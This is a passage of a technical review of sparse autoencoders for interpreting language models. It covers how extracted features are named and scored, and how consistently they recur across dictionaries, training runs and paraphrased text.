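One of its features fires on Arabic script. Arabic makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature fires. This precision is high for such a rare concept, because even if the feature fired on every Arabic token, it could fire on only about 3 in 10,000 non-Arabic tokens. Precision rises from 25% when the feature is barely active to 98% at high activations. Recall is weaker because the feature misses some instances of the prefix "al-", where a second Arabic feature fires instead.

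Inspecting individual neurons would not have revealed this feature, because its direction has sizeable coefficients on 27 of them. The neuron that correlates most strongly with it responds to a mixture of non-English languages.

To compare typical features with typical neurons, one of the researchers scored both without knowing which was which. He rated 412 activation ranges from 162 features and neurons on a 14-point scale, using examples from all levels of activation, not just the highest. The score also reflected whether the unit's effect on the output fitted the explanation. The median neuron scored 0, while the median range for features scored 12. The researchers considered anything above 8 quite interpretable.

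That difference is large, but it comes from one rater, who was also an author. The comparison also left out 460 of the 4,096 features because they never or almost never fired. Features also did better than neurons in a test with a language model. Anthropic's Claude read an explanation of when a unit fires, then had to distinguish the tokens that the unit promotes from random ones. It was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

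The researchers also trained an SAE on a copy of the transformer whose weights they had shuffled. Many of this SAE's features fired on single tokens, and most of the rest made no sense. So the interpretable features in the original model depend on what it learned, not just on patterns in the text.

One-layer language models are very weak, and it was unclear whether the method would work on a useful model. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial Anthropic model. They trained three SAEs on the residual stream halfway through the model, where they expected to find abstract concepts. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, which is less than one in 100,000 of the features in the largest dictionary. Of the features they checked, 82% had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in an earlier layer.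 Randomly chosen features were also easier to explain than randomly chosen neurons.

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained a TopK SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4 activations from 40 billion tokens. Much of their work went into preventing dead features, which stop firing during training and waste computation. Without countermeasures, up to 90% of the features in their tests died. They reduced this by starting each feature with matching encoder and decoder weights, and by training dead features to reconstruct what the active features missed.

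| Model | Features in the dictionary | Dead features |
|---|---|---|
| One-layer transformer | 4,096 | 4% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 1.0 million | 2% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 4.2 million | 35% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 33.6 million | 65% |
| GPT-4 | 16 million | 7% |

A feature counts as dead if it didn't fire in 10 million tokens for the two large models, or in 100 million examples for the small one. The largest dictionary for Claude has about 12 million live features and the one for GPT-4 has about 15 million, both fewer than the stated sizes suggest.

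Larger dictionaries reconstruct activations more accurately, but larger language models need larger dictionaries to reach the same error. When Gao and colleagues looked at random activations instead of the strongest ones, they found that many of the GPT-4 features still fired on unrelated things.

Outside researchers can't inspect the activations of Claude or GPT-4, so much of their work uses open models. The largest public collection of SAEs is Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), which covers the Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The company stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained more than a trillion parameters to produce it. The collection includes SAEs for the attention output, MLP output and residual stream of every layer (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, *Gemma Scope 2*, 2025). Most have about 16,000 or 262,000 features, and four layers of each model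 also have versions with a million. The SAEs use JumpReLU with a nested loss.

Each layer comes with several dictionary sizes and levels of sparsity, so users have to choose among these versions. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* suggests using a dictionary of 262,000 features, with roughly 30 to 60 active per token, to find features connected to a model's behaviour. This is practical advice and doesn't measure how many concepts the model has. McDougall and colleagues say researchers still don't agree on how to measure an SAE's quality.

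### What the reconstruction loses

One measure of what an SAE misses is unexplained variance, its average squared error divided by the error from always guessing the average activation vector. Templeton's three SAEs explained at least 65% of the variance, so up to 35% was missing. But a small error in x can matter a great deal to the output, and a large one can be harmless. Researchers therefore also replace the real activations with the rebuilt ones, let the model continue, and see how much worse its predictions become. They often report the result as

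share recovered = 1 − (loss with SAE − normal loss) / (loss with zeros − normal loss)

where "loss with zeros" means the model's loss when they set the activations to zero.

Bricken's sparse autoencoder with 4,096 features recovered 79% of what the neurons contribute, and the one with 131,072 features recovered 94.5%. Gao's sparse autoencoder recovered 98.2% on GPT-4.

The baseline makes that last figure look better than it is. Setting the residual stream to zero erases nearly everything the model has computed up to that point, so its loss becomes very large. Suppose the normal loss is 2 and the loss with zeros is 12. An SAE that raises the loss to 2.18 then recovers 98.2%, even though a difference of 0.18 can separate a strong language model from a much weaker one. Gao and colleagues therefore prefer to measure how much computation it would take to train a model with the same loss. With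 the SAE in place, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of its computation. That is much more damage than 1.8% suggests, though it doesn't mean that GPT-4 lost 90% of its abilities, because each further increase in computation lowers the loss by less.

McDougall and colleagues report the rise in loss directly, so they don't need the baseline. They also trained a few of their SAEs further to preserve the model's predictions as well as its activations, so that the features would include more of what affects the output.

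When researchers steer a model with an SAE, they usually keep the part that it failed to rebuild. Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* writes the activations as

x = x̂ + ε

and changes only the features in x̂, then adds the error ε back. The model works normally when no feature has changed, but only because the sum is exact by definition, as in Steerling. Anything in ε goes on affecting the output without appearing in the list of features.

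The missing share doesn't measure how many concepts are missing, because some of it may be noise and some may come from concepts that the SAE found but recovered at the wrong strength, like A and B in the example. Still, some concepts do seem to be missing. Claude 3 Sonnet can name every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them in their largest dictionary. The model may represent the others through combinations of features, just as "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together identify New York City. Either way, a missing feature is not good evidence that the model lacks the concept, and no dictionary so far lists everything a large model represents.

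Perfect reconstruction would not show that the features match the model's concepts. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely large dictionary could give every possible activation vector its own feature. It would reconstruct every vector with one active feature per token, but we would learn nothing from it about how the model organizes its concepts.

### Numbers without names

Training produces a table of encoder weights and a table of decoder directions. Each feature has a numbered row in each table. Bricken's label A/1/2357, for example, stands for transformer A, training run 1, feature 2357. In most SAEs the numbers are arbitrary, but in a nested dictionary low-numbered features tend to be broad and fire often.

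Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *SAEVerbalizer* that SAEs extract features well but don't explain them in words. For example, feature 31,164,353 in Templeton's largest dictionary is now known as the Golden Gate Bridge feature, but the SAE supplied only its number, weights and direction.

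## How extracted features get their names

A large dictionary needs millions of names, so language models write nearly all of them. Usually the model describes the text that activates a feature, as it would for a neuron. Newer methods also use the feature's effect on the output, or work from its decoder direction alone.

### Choosing the examples

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built an open-source naming pipeline and applied it to sparse autoencoders for Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They ran each model on 10 million tokens of web text and recorded where every feature fired. A larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, then wrote a short description of each feature from 40 excerpts of 32 tokens each, with the active tokens marked and their activations listed. They estimate that describing a million features costs $200.

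The choice of excerpts can change the name. Given the excerpts that activated one feature most strongly, the model described the concept of a buffer, something that separates or protects. When the researchers sampled excerpts from the whole range of activations, the description also covered "buff" and the television character Buffy, so the feature may respond partly to the letters. When the descriptions were used to predict which passages activate the feature, the broader one was right 93% of the time and the narrower one 74%.

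For another feature, the wider sample led to a worse description. The passages that activated it most strongly were about food, often leftovers, and the description based on them was right 89% of the time. From the wider sample, the model produced a vague description about words near prepositions and articles, which was right 54% of the time, barely better than guessing. On average, though, sampling from the whole range gave better results. Descriptions based on the strongest activations were better at ruling out passages that didn't activate the feature, but they missed more of the weak activations.

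The corpus also limits which features can get a name. In a dictionary of 131,000 features, 15% never fired on the web text, so they had no activations to describe. On a corpus closer to the SAE's training data, only 1% never fired.

### Detection and fuzzing

Paulo and colleagues introduced two tests that are at least five times cheaper than simulation scoring. In detection, a scoring model reads the description and a few passages and judges which passages activate the feature. In fuzzing, some tokens in each passage are marked, and the scoring model judges whether they fit the description. The marked tokens are the ones that activated the feature in some passages but not in others.

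For each feature, the researchers used 100 passages that activated it, ten from each tenth of its activation range, and 100 that didn't. The table gives the median share of correct judgements for a dictionary trained on Gemma 2 9B, with two baselines.

| Description | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Written for a trained SAE's feature | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Written for an untrained SAE's feature | 0.55 | 0.54 |
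| Taken at random | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Fuzzing and detection catch different mistakes. One description, "Verbs that link a subject to additional information", scored 0.90 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection. A marked "is" fitted the description, but verbs like this occur in most passages, so the description didn't help the scoring model identify the passages that activate the feature. Fuzzing scores had the highest rank correlation with human ratings of the descriptions, at 0.69, compared with 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection.

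Detection measures both the recall and the precision of a name, but half of the passages in the test activate the feature. As with Goodfire's test of neuron descriptions, precision would be much lower in ordinary text, where the feature activates less often. The random passages in the test also include few near misses.

A name may also work less well on unfamiliar text. Bouchacourt and Brison (2026), in *Explanations that Transfer*, trained SAEs on embeddings, which represent a whole text as one vector, for a medical search system. A language model described the features using one collection of texts, then used the descriptions to predict whether each feature would fire on new texts. For one SAE, the correlation between predicted and actual firing was 0.44 in the same collection and between 0.23 and 0.33 in five others. Giving the model raw examples instead of a description lowered all six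 correlations. Five medical experts did much better, with their combined judgement right on 27 of 30 passages, but the features in their test came from the 60 with the best scores.

Vague wording in descriptions remains a problem, as it was for neurons. In *Semantic Regexes*, Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025) replaced free text with a structured language, similar to the formal language that Huang and colleagues suggested. The structured descriptions were as accurate as ordinary ones, but shorter and more consistent. In user studies, they also helped people understand what features respond to.

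### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

The Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet has the best-known name of any feature, and the evidence for that name is better than for most. Templeton and colleagues tried to establish that the bridge is reliably present in the text when the feature fires, which they call specificity and which corresponds to precision. They also tried to establish that changing the feature's activation changes the model's behaviour in a relevant way, which corresponds to effect.

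To measure the specificity of the Golden Gate Bridge feature, Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus rate about 1,000 of its activations on a scale from 0 (the description was irrelevant to the text) to 3 (the description cleanly identified the text that activated the feature). Essentially all of the strongest activations were on references to the bridge, but weaker ones also occurred on references to related tourist attractions, similar bridges and other monuments. The evidence therefore supports high precision only for strong activations.

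When Anthropic announced the work, it reported that the feature also fires on discussions of the bridge in Japanese, Chinese and Greek, and on pictures of it, although the SAE was trained only on text. This is some evidence of recall, because a feature that detected only the English name would miss them. But measuring recall would require collecting references to the bridge and counting how many the feature misses.

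The evidence for the feature's effect comes from steering. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* reports that when researchers turned the feature up, the model's replies began to focus on the bridge. This supports the claim about the feature's effect but not the claim about its use, which researchers would have to test by removing the feature.

*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the feature is usually unrelated to the bridge when it is active, so naming it after its strongest activations gives a false sense of security. One suggestion in the discussion was to ignore activations below about half of the maximum.

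A threshold like this makes the name more precise but lowers recall. Suppose a feature fires 1,000 times, and 98 of its 100 strong activations are about the bridge, but only 90 of its 900 weak ones are. The name's precision is then 18.8%. Counting only strong activations raises precision to 98% but discards 90 of the 188 activations about the bridge. It also leaves the weak activations unexplained, although they may still affect the model's output.

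Templeton and colleagues chose this feature and three others for detailed study because all four were easy to interpret, so we can't use its name to judge how good a typical feature's name is.

### An audit of 200 published names

The public website Neuronpedia publishes machine-written descriptions of SAE features. In a study published in August 2026, Meng and colleagues wanted to use these descriptions as training data and first checked some by hand. They drew 200 random features from one Gemma Scope 2 dictionary of about 262,000 features, trained on layer 31 of the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model.

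| Result of the check | Features | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Top-activating examples had no coherent pattern | 155 | 77.5% |
| Coherent pattern, inaccurate description | 22 | 11.0% |
| Coherent pattern, accurate description | 23 | 11.5% |

Even when the examples had a clear pattern, the published description was wrong about half the time. This is much worse than one might expect from Paulo's median scores. However, a description can score well above chance on detection and still be inaccurate, and the two studies used different models and dictionaries.

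The audit covers one dictionary at one layer, and the researchers made the judgments themselves. Because the sample is small, sampling error alone gives a range of about 8% to 17% for the share of features with both a coherent pattern and an accurate description.

Users of the dictionary may also see better names than the audit suggests. Meng and colleagues noticed that good descriptions were more common among low-numbered features, which tend to fire more often in a nested dictionary. Someone looking up the features active in a particular sentence would therefore encounter these features more often than in a random sample.

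The researchers judged each feature's coherence only by the text that activated it most strongly. A feature could seem incoherent by that measure and still have a clear effect on the output.

### Naming a feature by its effect

Paulo and colleagues found such a feature in Gemma 2 9B. It makes the model produce words related to reputation, but they found no simple description of the text that activates it. They therefore also tested descriptions of what features do. A scoring model reads text that the language model wrote with the feature turned up, and text that it wrote normally. The description's score is

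S = average log p(description | steered text) − average log p(description | normal text)

where p is the probability that the scoring model gives to the description after reading the text. A positive score means that the steered text makes the description more likely. The researchers compared features at equal steering strength, because a strong enough push can make the model repeat the same few words, which are easy to describe. Features with low fuzzing scores tended to do slightly better on this test, so some features that look meaningless from their inputs have effects that are easy to describe.

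Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, argue that descriptions used for steering should be based on the feature's effect on the model's output. One of their two methods lists the tokens that the feature's direction promotes most, much as Geva and colleagues did for neurons. The other amplifies the feature and lists the tokens whose scores change most. The resulting descriptions were often more abstract than those from the usual method, which uses text that activates the feature. Combining all three methods gave the best results for predicting both what activates a feature and what effect it has.

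A combined description can hide differences between what activates a feature and what the feature promotes. *From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, September 2026) uses an AI agent, DAFI, to write a separate description of each, and a third of how the two are connected. DAFI tests each description, revises those that fail, and repeats this up to ten times.

A language model tests the first description by writing prompts that should activate the feature and closely related prompts that shouldn't. The second description gains points for covering tokens the feature promotes and loses points for covering tokens it suppresses. A language model rates the third description from 1 to 5.

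On 100 features from Gemma 2 2B, DAFI scored 91.4% for input descriptions, compared with 78.3% for an earlier agent. For output descriptions, it scored 66.7%, compared with 27.8% for Gur-Arieh's token-change method. DAFI had an advantage because it could revise its descriptions using the same kinds of score that the researchers used to compare the methods.

Liu, Li and colleagues then compared the two sides for 215 features whose input and output descriptions had both passed.

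| Relation between input and output | Share | Activated by | Promotes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same concept | 29.3% | construction materials | mortar, limestone, blocks |
| Different but connected concepts | 63.7% | tourism | Malibu, Kauai, Puglia |
| No established connection | 7.0% | "progress" and related forms | British forms such as "whilst" and "enquiry" |

An accurate description of what activates a feature is therefore often an incomplete guide to its effect, and occasionally no guide. But the researchers, who sorted the features with help from a language model, used a strict standard for "same concept". For example, they counted a feature that fires on legal citations and promotes "statutes" and "enacted" as having different input and output concepts, even though someone who steered with it expecting legal language would get roughly what they wanted.

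### Naming a feature from its direction alone

Scanning a large corpus for every new dictionary is expensive. Meng and colleagues therefore trained a language model, which they call a verbalizer, to name a feature from its decoder direction without seeing any text that activates it. The model reads a fixed prompt ending in "The target concept is:". At the layer where the SAE was trained, the researchers add the feature's direction to the hidden states of the prompt's last four tokens:

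h′ = h + α n v

Here h is the hidden state at one of those tokens, v is the decoder direction scaled to length 1, n is the average length of the hidden states, and α is 0.2. The model's later layers turn the altered states into a name.

Without training, the model almost never produced the published name. Meng and colleagues trained its later layers on up to 48,000 Neuronpedia descriptions that another model had judged coherent, specific and well supported by examples. They tested it on other features whose descriptions had passed similar checks, and a judge compared its names with the published ones.

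The best version of the verbalizer matched the published descriptions for 52.3% of these features, 56.1% of those that met a stricter standard, and 80.5% of the low-numbered features that met that standard. The verbalizer also worked on a smaller dictionary from the same layer without further training. When the researchers added the directions for "love and enthusiasm" and "coffee and its contexts" together, it produced "love of coffee", so it seems to extract meaning from the directions.

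These percentages measure agreement with the published descriptions, not accuracy. The descriptions are themselves guesses based on top-activating examples, and a model trained on them can learn their mistakes. The judge also accepted names that were broader or narrower than the published one, or closely associated with it. The test left out features whose descriptions had failed the checks, which would rule out most of the features in the audit.

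Suppose 80% of the published descriptions are right, and the verbalizer agrees with 56% of all the published descriptions. Assume also that two descriptions that agree are both right or both wrong, and that a description that disagrees with a right one is wrong. The verbalizer's accuracy could then range from 36%, if it reproduces all the published mistakes, to 76%, if it corrects them all.

Some of the verbalizer's disagreements with Neuronpedia seem to be improvements. Neuronpedia describes one feature as "lasting, enduring, eternal states", while the verbalizer named it "forever", which was consistently the token with the highest activation.

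### Starting from a concept

A researcher can also start with a concept and look for a feature that represents it, as sparse probing does with neurons. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes an agent that writes sets of prompts and looks for features that distinguish the sets and have a coherent meaning. The agent found features for particular languages and others relevant to safety.

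Searches like this rank features by a discovery score, which measures how closely a feature's activation follows a concept or behaviour. The score can be a correlation, a difference between averages, or the feature's weight in a linear probe. Researchers often then steer with the top features or remove them, assuming that a high score means a large effect.

Guo, Li and Chen tested that assumption in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (October 2026). In one example, Gemma 2 9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the completion of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". A discovery method had selected 39 features for the task. Removing the top-ranked feature barely changed the probability. Removing the one ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, although this changed the model's activations only a quarter as much. Calling either one the "Turkish" feature because of its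 rank would have misdescribed its effect on this prompt. Guo, Li and Chen chose the example after seeing their results, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

They also prove that discovery scores can't generally determine a feature's effect. Suppose a layer has two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and x₂ is zero on every prompt a researcher collects. One model's output is x₁, and another's is x₁ + 5x₂. Their outputs are identical on these prompts, so every discovery score is the same for both models. But if the researcher steers by adding 1 to x₂, the first model's output stays the same and the second's rises by 5.

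Guo and colleagues grouped prompts by task, answer and length, with at most eleven prompts per group in their test data. The activations in a group can therefore vary in at most ten independent directions, in a space with thousands of dimensions. Steering typically moved the activations almost entirely outside those directions.

The missing information comes from the model's slopes. If Δ is the change that an intervention makes to the activations, and ∇F is the slope of the output with respect to them, the estimated effect is

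α = average of Δ · ∇F

Calculating the slopes for each prompt takes one backward pass, the same operation that training uses. Guo and colleagues compared these estimates with predictions from linear probes in four pairs of models and SAEs, covering GPT-2, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. When removing a feature had some effect, the slopes correctly predicted whether the output would rise or fall in 91% to 97% of cases, compared with 17% to 35% for the probes.

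The probes did worse than a coin toss, perhaps partly because they used only the last token of the prompt. If a feature fires only on earlier tokens, such a probe predicts that removing it will have no effect, which is wrong whether the actual effect is a rise or a fall. The probes also exaggerated the size of effects, typically by a factor of tens to hundreds compared with the slopes.

Choosing features by their slopes gave larger effects on new prompts than choosing them by correlation, statistical tests or probe weights. But slopes describe small changes, so they become less reliable as steering gets stronger. They also measure a feature's effect on one chosen answer, such as "Turkish", so we can use them to test what a name implies about that answer, but not to find the name.

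## Whether extracted features recur and cover their concepts

The usual methods for naming a feature rarely test for cases it misses. They also rely on a single dictionary, although another training run on the same data might have produced different features. A feature called "starts with S" is less useful if it doesn't activate on some S-words. It is also weaker evidence about the language model if it doesn't reappear when researchers retrain the sparse autoencoder.

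### Splitting and absorption

Nested dictionaries are meant to limit feature splitting, in which a broad feature becomes several narrower ones as the dictionary grows. For example, Bricken and colleagues found that a feature for base64, a way of encoding data as text, split into separate features for letters, digits and encoded ASCII text.

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, studied splitting using the first letters of words, where the right answer is known for every token. In one Gemma Scope dictionary for Gemma 2 2B, they found one feature for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another for tokens that start with an uppercase "L". Neither feature catches every token that starts with the letter, but a classifier using both does much better than one using either alone. They don't consider this a serious problem, because both features are easy to find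 and name.

Absorption is harder to notice. Feature 6510 in another of these dictionaries detects "starts with S" with an F1 of 0.81, but it doesn't fire on the word "short". A narrower feature, number 1085, fires instead. Feature 1085 has only about a fifth as large a component along the "starts with S" direction as feature 6510, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it adds roughly the same amount along that direction.

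Removing feature 1085 weakened Gemma's preference for the right first letter far more than removing any other feature did. After the researchers took the "starts with S" component out of the feature's direction, removing the feature no longer had a significant effect. Feature 6510 therefore means "starts with S, except for some words", and feature 1085 means "short" plus information about the word's first letter, so the obvious names for both are wrong.

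Top-activating examples can't reveal this, because the examples for feature 6510 would all start with S. A detection test would probably miss it too, because its positive examples are passages that already activate the feature, and few of its random passages would depend on the word "short".

### How sparsity rewards absorption

Suppose p is the direction for "starts with S" and c is the direction for "short". Both have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. The model's activations are p on most S-words and p + c on "short". An SAE can rebuild these activations perfectly in two ways.

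| Dictionary | Directions | Features active on "short" | Sum of activations on "short" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | p and c | 2 | 2 |
| Absorbed | p and (p + c)/√2 | 1 | 1.41 |

In the absorbed dictionary, the broad feature can have encoder weights p − c. Their dot product with p is 1, so the feature fires on most S-words, and their dot product with p + c is 0, so it does not fire on "short". The L1 penalty favours this dictionary because the sum of the activations is smaller. TopK favours it because leaving the broad feature inactive frees a place for another feature. *C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that both methods have this preference whenever the reconstruction is equally good.

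Chanin and colleagues produced absorption in a small experiment with four artificial features. The SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently, but when one feature occurred only with another, the SAE absorbed the broader one. Many concepts are related this way. For example, every mention of a poodle is also a mention of a dog.

They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and it was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries. Their count is probably too low, because it includes only cases where the broad feature did not activate at all and a single other feature clearly carried the information. The count also stops at layer 17 of Gemma's 26, because by then attention has moved the first-letter information to another token. The benchmark suite *SAEBench* (2025) avoids this limit by measuring components along the letter's direction instead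 of removing features.

### A penalty against both problems

The L1 penalty and TopK consider one token at a time. Jin and colleagues add a penalty that compares a feature's activations across a whole batch. For two features, its basic form is

‖z₁‖ + ‖z₂‖

where z₁ lists the first feature's activations on every example in the batch, z₂ does the same for the second, and ‖z‖ is the square root of the sum of squares. Take a batch of 20 S-words, one of which is "short":

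| Dictionary | L1 penalty | Batch penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Separate | 20 + 1 = 21 | √20 + 1 = 5.47 |
| Absorbed | 19 + 1.41 = 20.41 | √19 + 1.41 = 5.77 |

The L1 penalty favours absorption, and the batch penalty works against this by favouring separate concepts. To avoid merging unrelated concepts, the full version pairs each feature only with the one most similar in direction, and gives a pair more weight the more similar its two features are.

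In this example, the basic penalty loses its advantage if "short" makes up half or more of the S-words. The general proof has a similar condition, which held for 88.1% of the 4,555 absorption pairs the researchers checked. Jin and colleagues report less splitting and less absorption without the rise in reconstruction error that nested dictionaries cause. But less splitting isn't always better, since someone studying capital letters would want to keep the two "L" features apart.

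### Features that drop out under paraphrase

A feature can also miss cases for reasons other than absorption. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) tested how often features activate on generated text that resembles the text that activates them. Most features did well. But of 1,347 features with interpretability scores of at least 0.9, 82 (about 6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, meaning they did not activate on at least half of the similar texts. Of those 82, 23 had a sensitivity of 0.2 or less.

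In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how often a feature that fires on a text still fires on a paraphrase of it. They trained TopK SAEs on GPT-2 with three dictionary sizes and three values of k, the number of features that TopK keeps. The table gives the average sensitivity of rare features, which they define as those active on 0.5% to 5% of inputs.

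| What varied | Settings | Sensitivity of rare features |
|---|---|---|
| Value of k | 32, 64, 128 | 64.5%, 59.1%, 49.7% |
| Dictionary size | 3,072, 6,144, 12,288 | 57.5%, 58.9%, 57.0% |

Raising k improved reconstruction but made rare features less reliable. Dictionary size made little difference. As k grows, TopK also selects features with weaker scores, and many of these scores are close together, so a small change in wording can push a feature below the cutoff. Features just above the cutoff dropped out 94.1% of the time, compared with 0.6% for those furthest above it.

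Huang and colleagues therefore added a training term that keeps the features active on a text ranked above their closest competitors on a paraphrase of that text. This raised the sensitivity of rare features by 8.8 percentage points and left reconstruction about as good as before.

A dropout is not always an error, since a feature for one particular word should stop firing when the paraphrase replaces that word. The study's averages leave out features active on less than 0.5% of inputs. In a Gemma Scope 2 dictionary with 262,000 features and 60 active per token, a typical feature fires on about 0.02% of tokens, so we don't know how well these results apply to such features.

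Lowering k, the number of features kept active, increases absorption, but raising it makes rare features less stable under paraphrase. Changing k alone therefore can't solve both problems.

### Training again with a different seed

SAE training starts from random weights, which are set by a number called the seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the seed. They matched every feature in one SAE with a counterpart in another and compared each pair by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. They counted a feature as shared if the similarity was at least 0.7 for both the encoder weights and the decoder direction.

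Separate training runs of an SAE with 32,768 features on Pythia-160M, a small open language model, shared 42% of their features. For Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 features, the figure was 30%. Even with nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of one run's features appeared in none of the others.

Many of the unshared features had good descriptions. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 on detection. Its similarity to its counterpart in the other run was only 0.10. A high detection score is therefore not evidence that another run would find the same feature.

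Earlier results were more encouraging. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reported that its training was robust to a change of seed. Paulo and Belrose note that earlier studies of GPT-2, which found more than 90% of features shared, used smaller dictionaries and an L1 penalty instead of TopK. In their own tests, overlap fell with larger dictionaries and larger k, and rose with longer training.

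In *Position*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) reply that high consistency is achievable. Their TopK SAEs for Pythia-160M had an average similarity of 0.80 between matched features. This is compatible with the 42%, because an average can be high even when many matches are poor. For example, the average would be 0.80 if 75% of pairs had a similarity of 0.95 and 25% had 0.35. Their dictionaries were also half the size of those behind the 42%, came from a different part of the model, and used the settings that gave the highest consistency.

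Features with similar directions usually had similar meanings. A language model rated how similar the two features' descriptions were on a scale from 1 to 10. The average was 8.3 for pairs with a directional similarity above 0.58, and 1.7 for pairs below about 0.11.

### Which features recur

Features that fire often recur more reliably. In the TopK SAEs that Song and colleagues trained, average similarity was 0.51 for features that fired fewer than 2.4 times per million tokens, and 0.96 for those that fired more than 26,700 times.

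Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. They compared decoder directions using the same cutoff of 0.7. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. They call a feature stable if it reappears in at least 95% of runs and unstable if it reappears in at most 5%. The table compares SAE designs on the same layer.

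| Design | Active features per token | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 60.2% | 3.8% |

The L1 design is the most stable but reconstructs activations least well. JumpReLU reconstructs them as well as TopK and has fewer unstable features, though it uses slightly more features per token. Song and colleagues, by contrast, found TopK more consistent than the L1 design. Many features in their L1 dictionary rarely fired, which lowered its average consistency. The ranking of designs may therefore depend on how researchers tune them and measure consistency.

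The unstable features fired on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for the stable ones. They also tended to respond to fragments of words, and 39% of their descriptions contained the word "substring", compared with 11% for stable features. Removing unstable features did little damage to reconstruction or next-token predictions, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones. But the damage was averaged over ordinary text, so a rare feature could still matter a great deal in the few cases where it fires.

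Although the individual unstable features change from run to run, together they span much the same set of directions. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with 100 artificial features in a 32-dimensional space. Eighty had unrelated directions and reappeared in nearly every run. The other 20 all lay in one plane and reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Many different sets of directions can rebuild the same plane, and each run learns one of them. This could explain much of the instability in real models, but the researchers don't claim that it explains all of it.

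Longer training reduces the share of unstable features, but the share levels off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. Pooling features from several SAEs worked better. The researchers removed near-duplicates from the pool, kept the 16,384 features that recurred most often, and briefly trained the resulting dictionary. It contained few unstable features and reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary one, but the method requires training several SAEs instead of one.

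### No canonical dictionary

Even if SAEs trained from different seeds learned the same features, those features might still depend on dictionary size. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) argue in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* that SAEs don't produce a canonical set of features, which they define as one that is unique, complete and atomic. A set is atomic if none of its features breaks down into simpler ones.

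One test of completeness inserts features from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. If reconstruction improves, the smaller dictionary was missing that information, and if it gets worse, the information was already there and is now counted twice. Of the 1,536 features in one GPT-2 dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart in a dictionary half the size, including one that fired on the phrase "make sure". Adding these features tended to improve reconstruction, so the smaller dictionary was incomplete.

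To test whether SAE features can be broken into simpler ones, researchers trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of an SAE with 49,152 features. This "meta-SAE" had 2,304 features and used about four of them to rebuild each direction. It broke down the feature for Albert Einstein into science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of a feature's parts, a language model picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, against 20% by chance.

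Sparsity encourages such combinations for much the same reason that it encourages absorption. Six features are enough for three colours and three shapes, but a blue square then activates two of them. With nine features, one for each combination, each picture activates only one.

The evidence against completeness is stronger than the evidence against atomic features. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, which means much of the "Einstein" direction may not come from the listed parts. A language model could also use "Einstein" as a single unit even if its direction resembles a sum of other directions. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist, and suggest trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that suits the task.

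Two dictionaries can also both be accurate and still differ. In one of Song and colleagues' simulations, the SAE had twice as many features as the data. The learned features matched the true ones closely, at 0.95, but two runs matched each other less well, at 0.77. Because the SAE has more features than it needs, each run can represent the same true feature slightly differently. A feature that fails to recur may therefore still be accurate, though its name may apply only to one dictionary.

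### Autoencoders trained on random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, replaced the weights of Pythia models with random numbers with the same average and spread, which left the models unable to predict text. The researchers trained SAEs on these models' activations in the usual way and had a language model describe the features. For the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, the descriptions scored about as well on fuzzing as those for the trained model.

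The random models' scores were meaningful because each token kept a consistent vector, so an SAE could find features for particular words. A description such as "the word 'however'" can therefore be correct even if the model has learned nothing. In a control test that gave every occurrence of a token a new random vector, the scores fell almost to chance.

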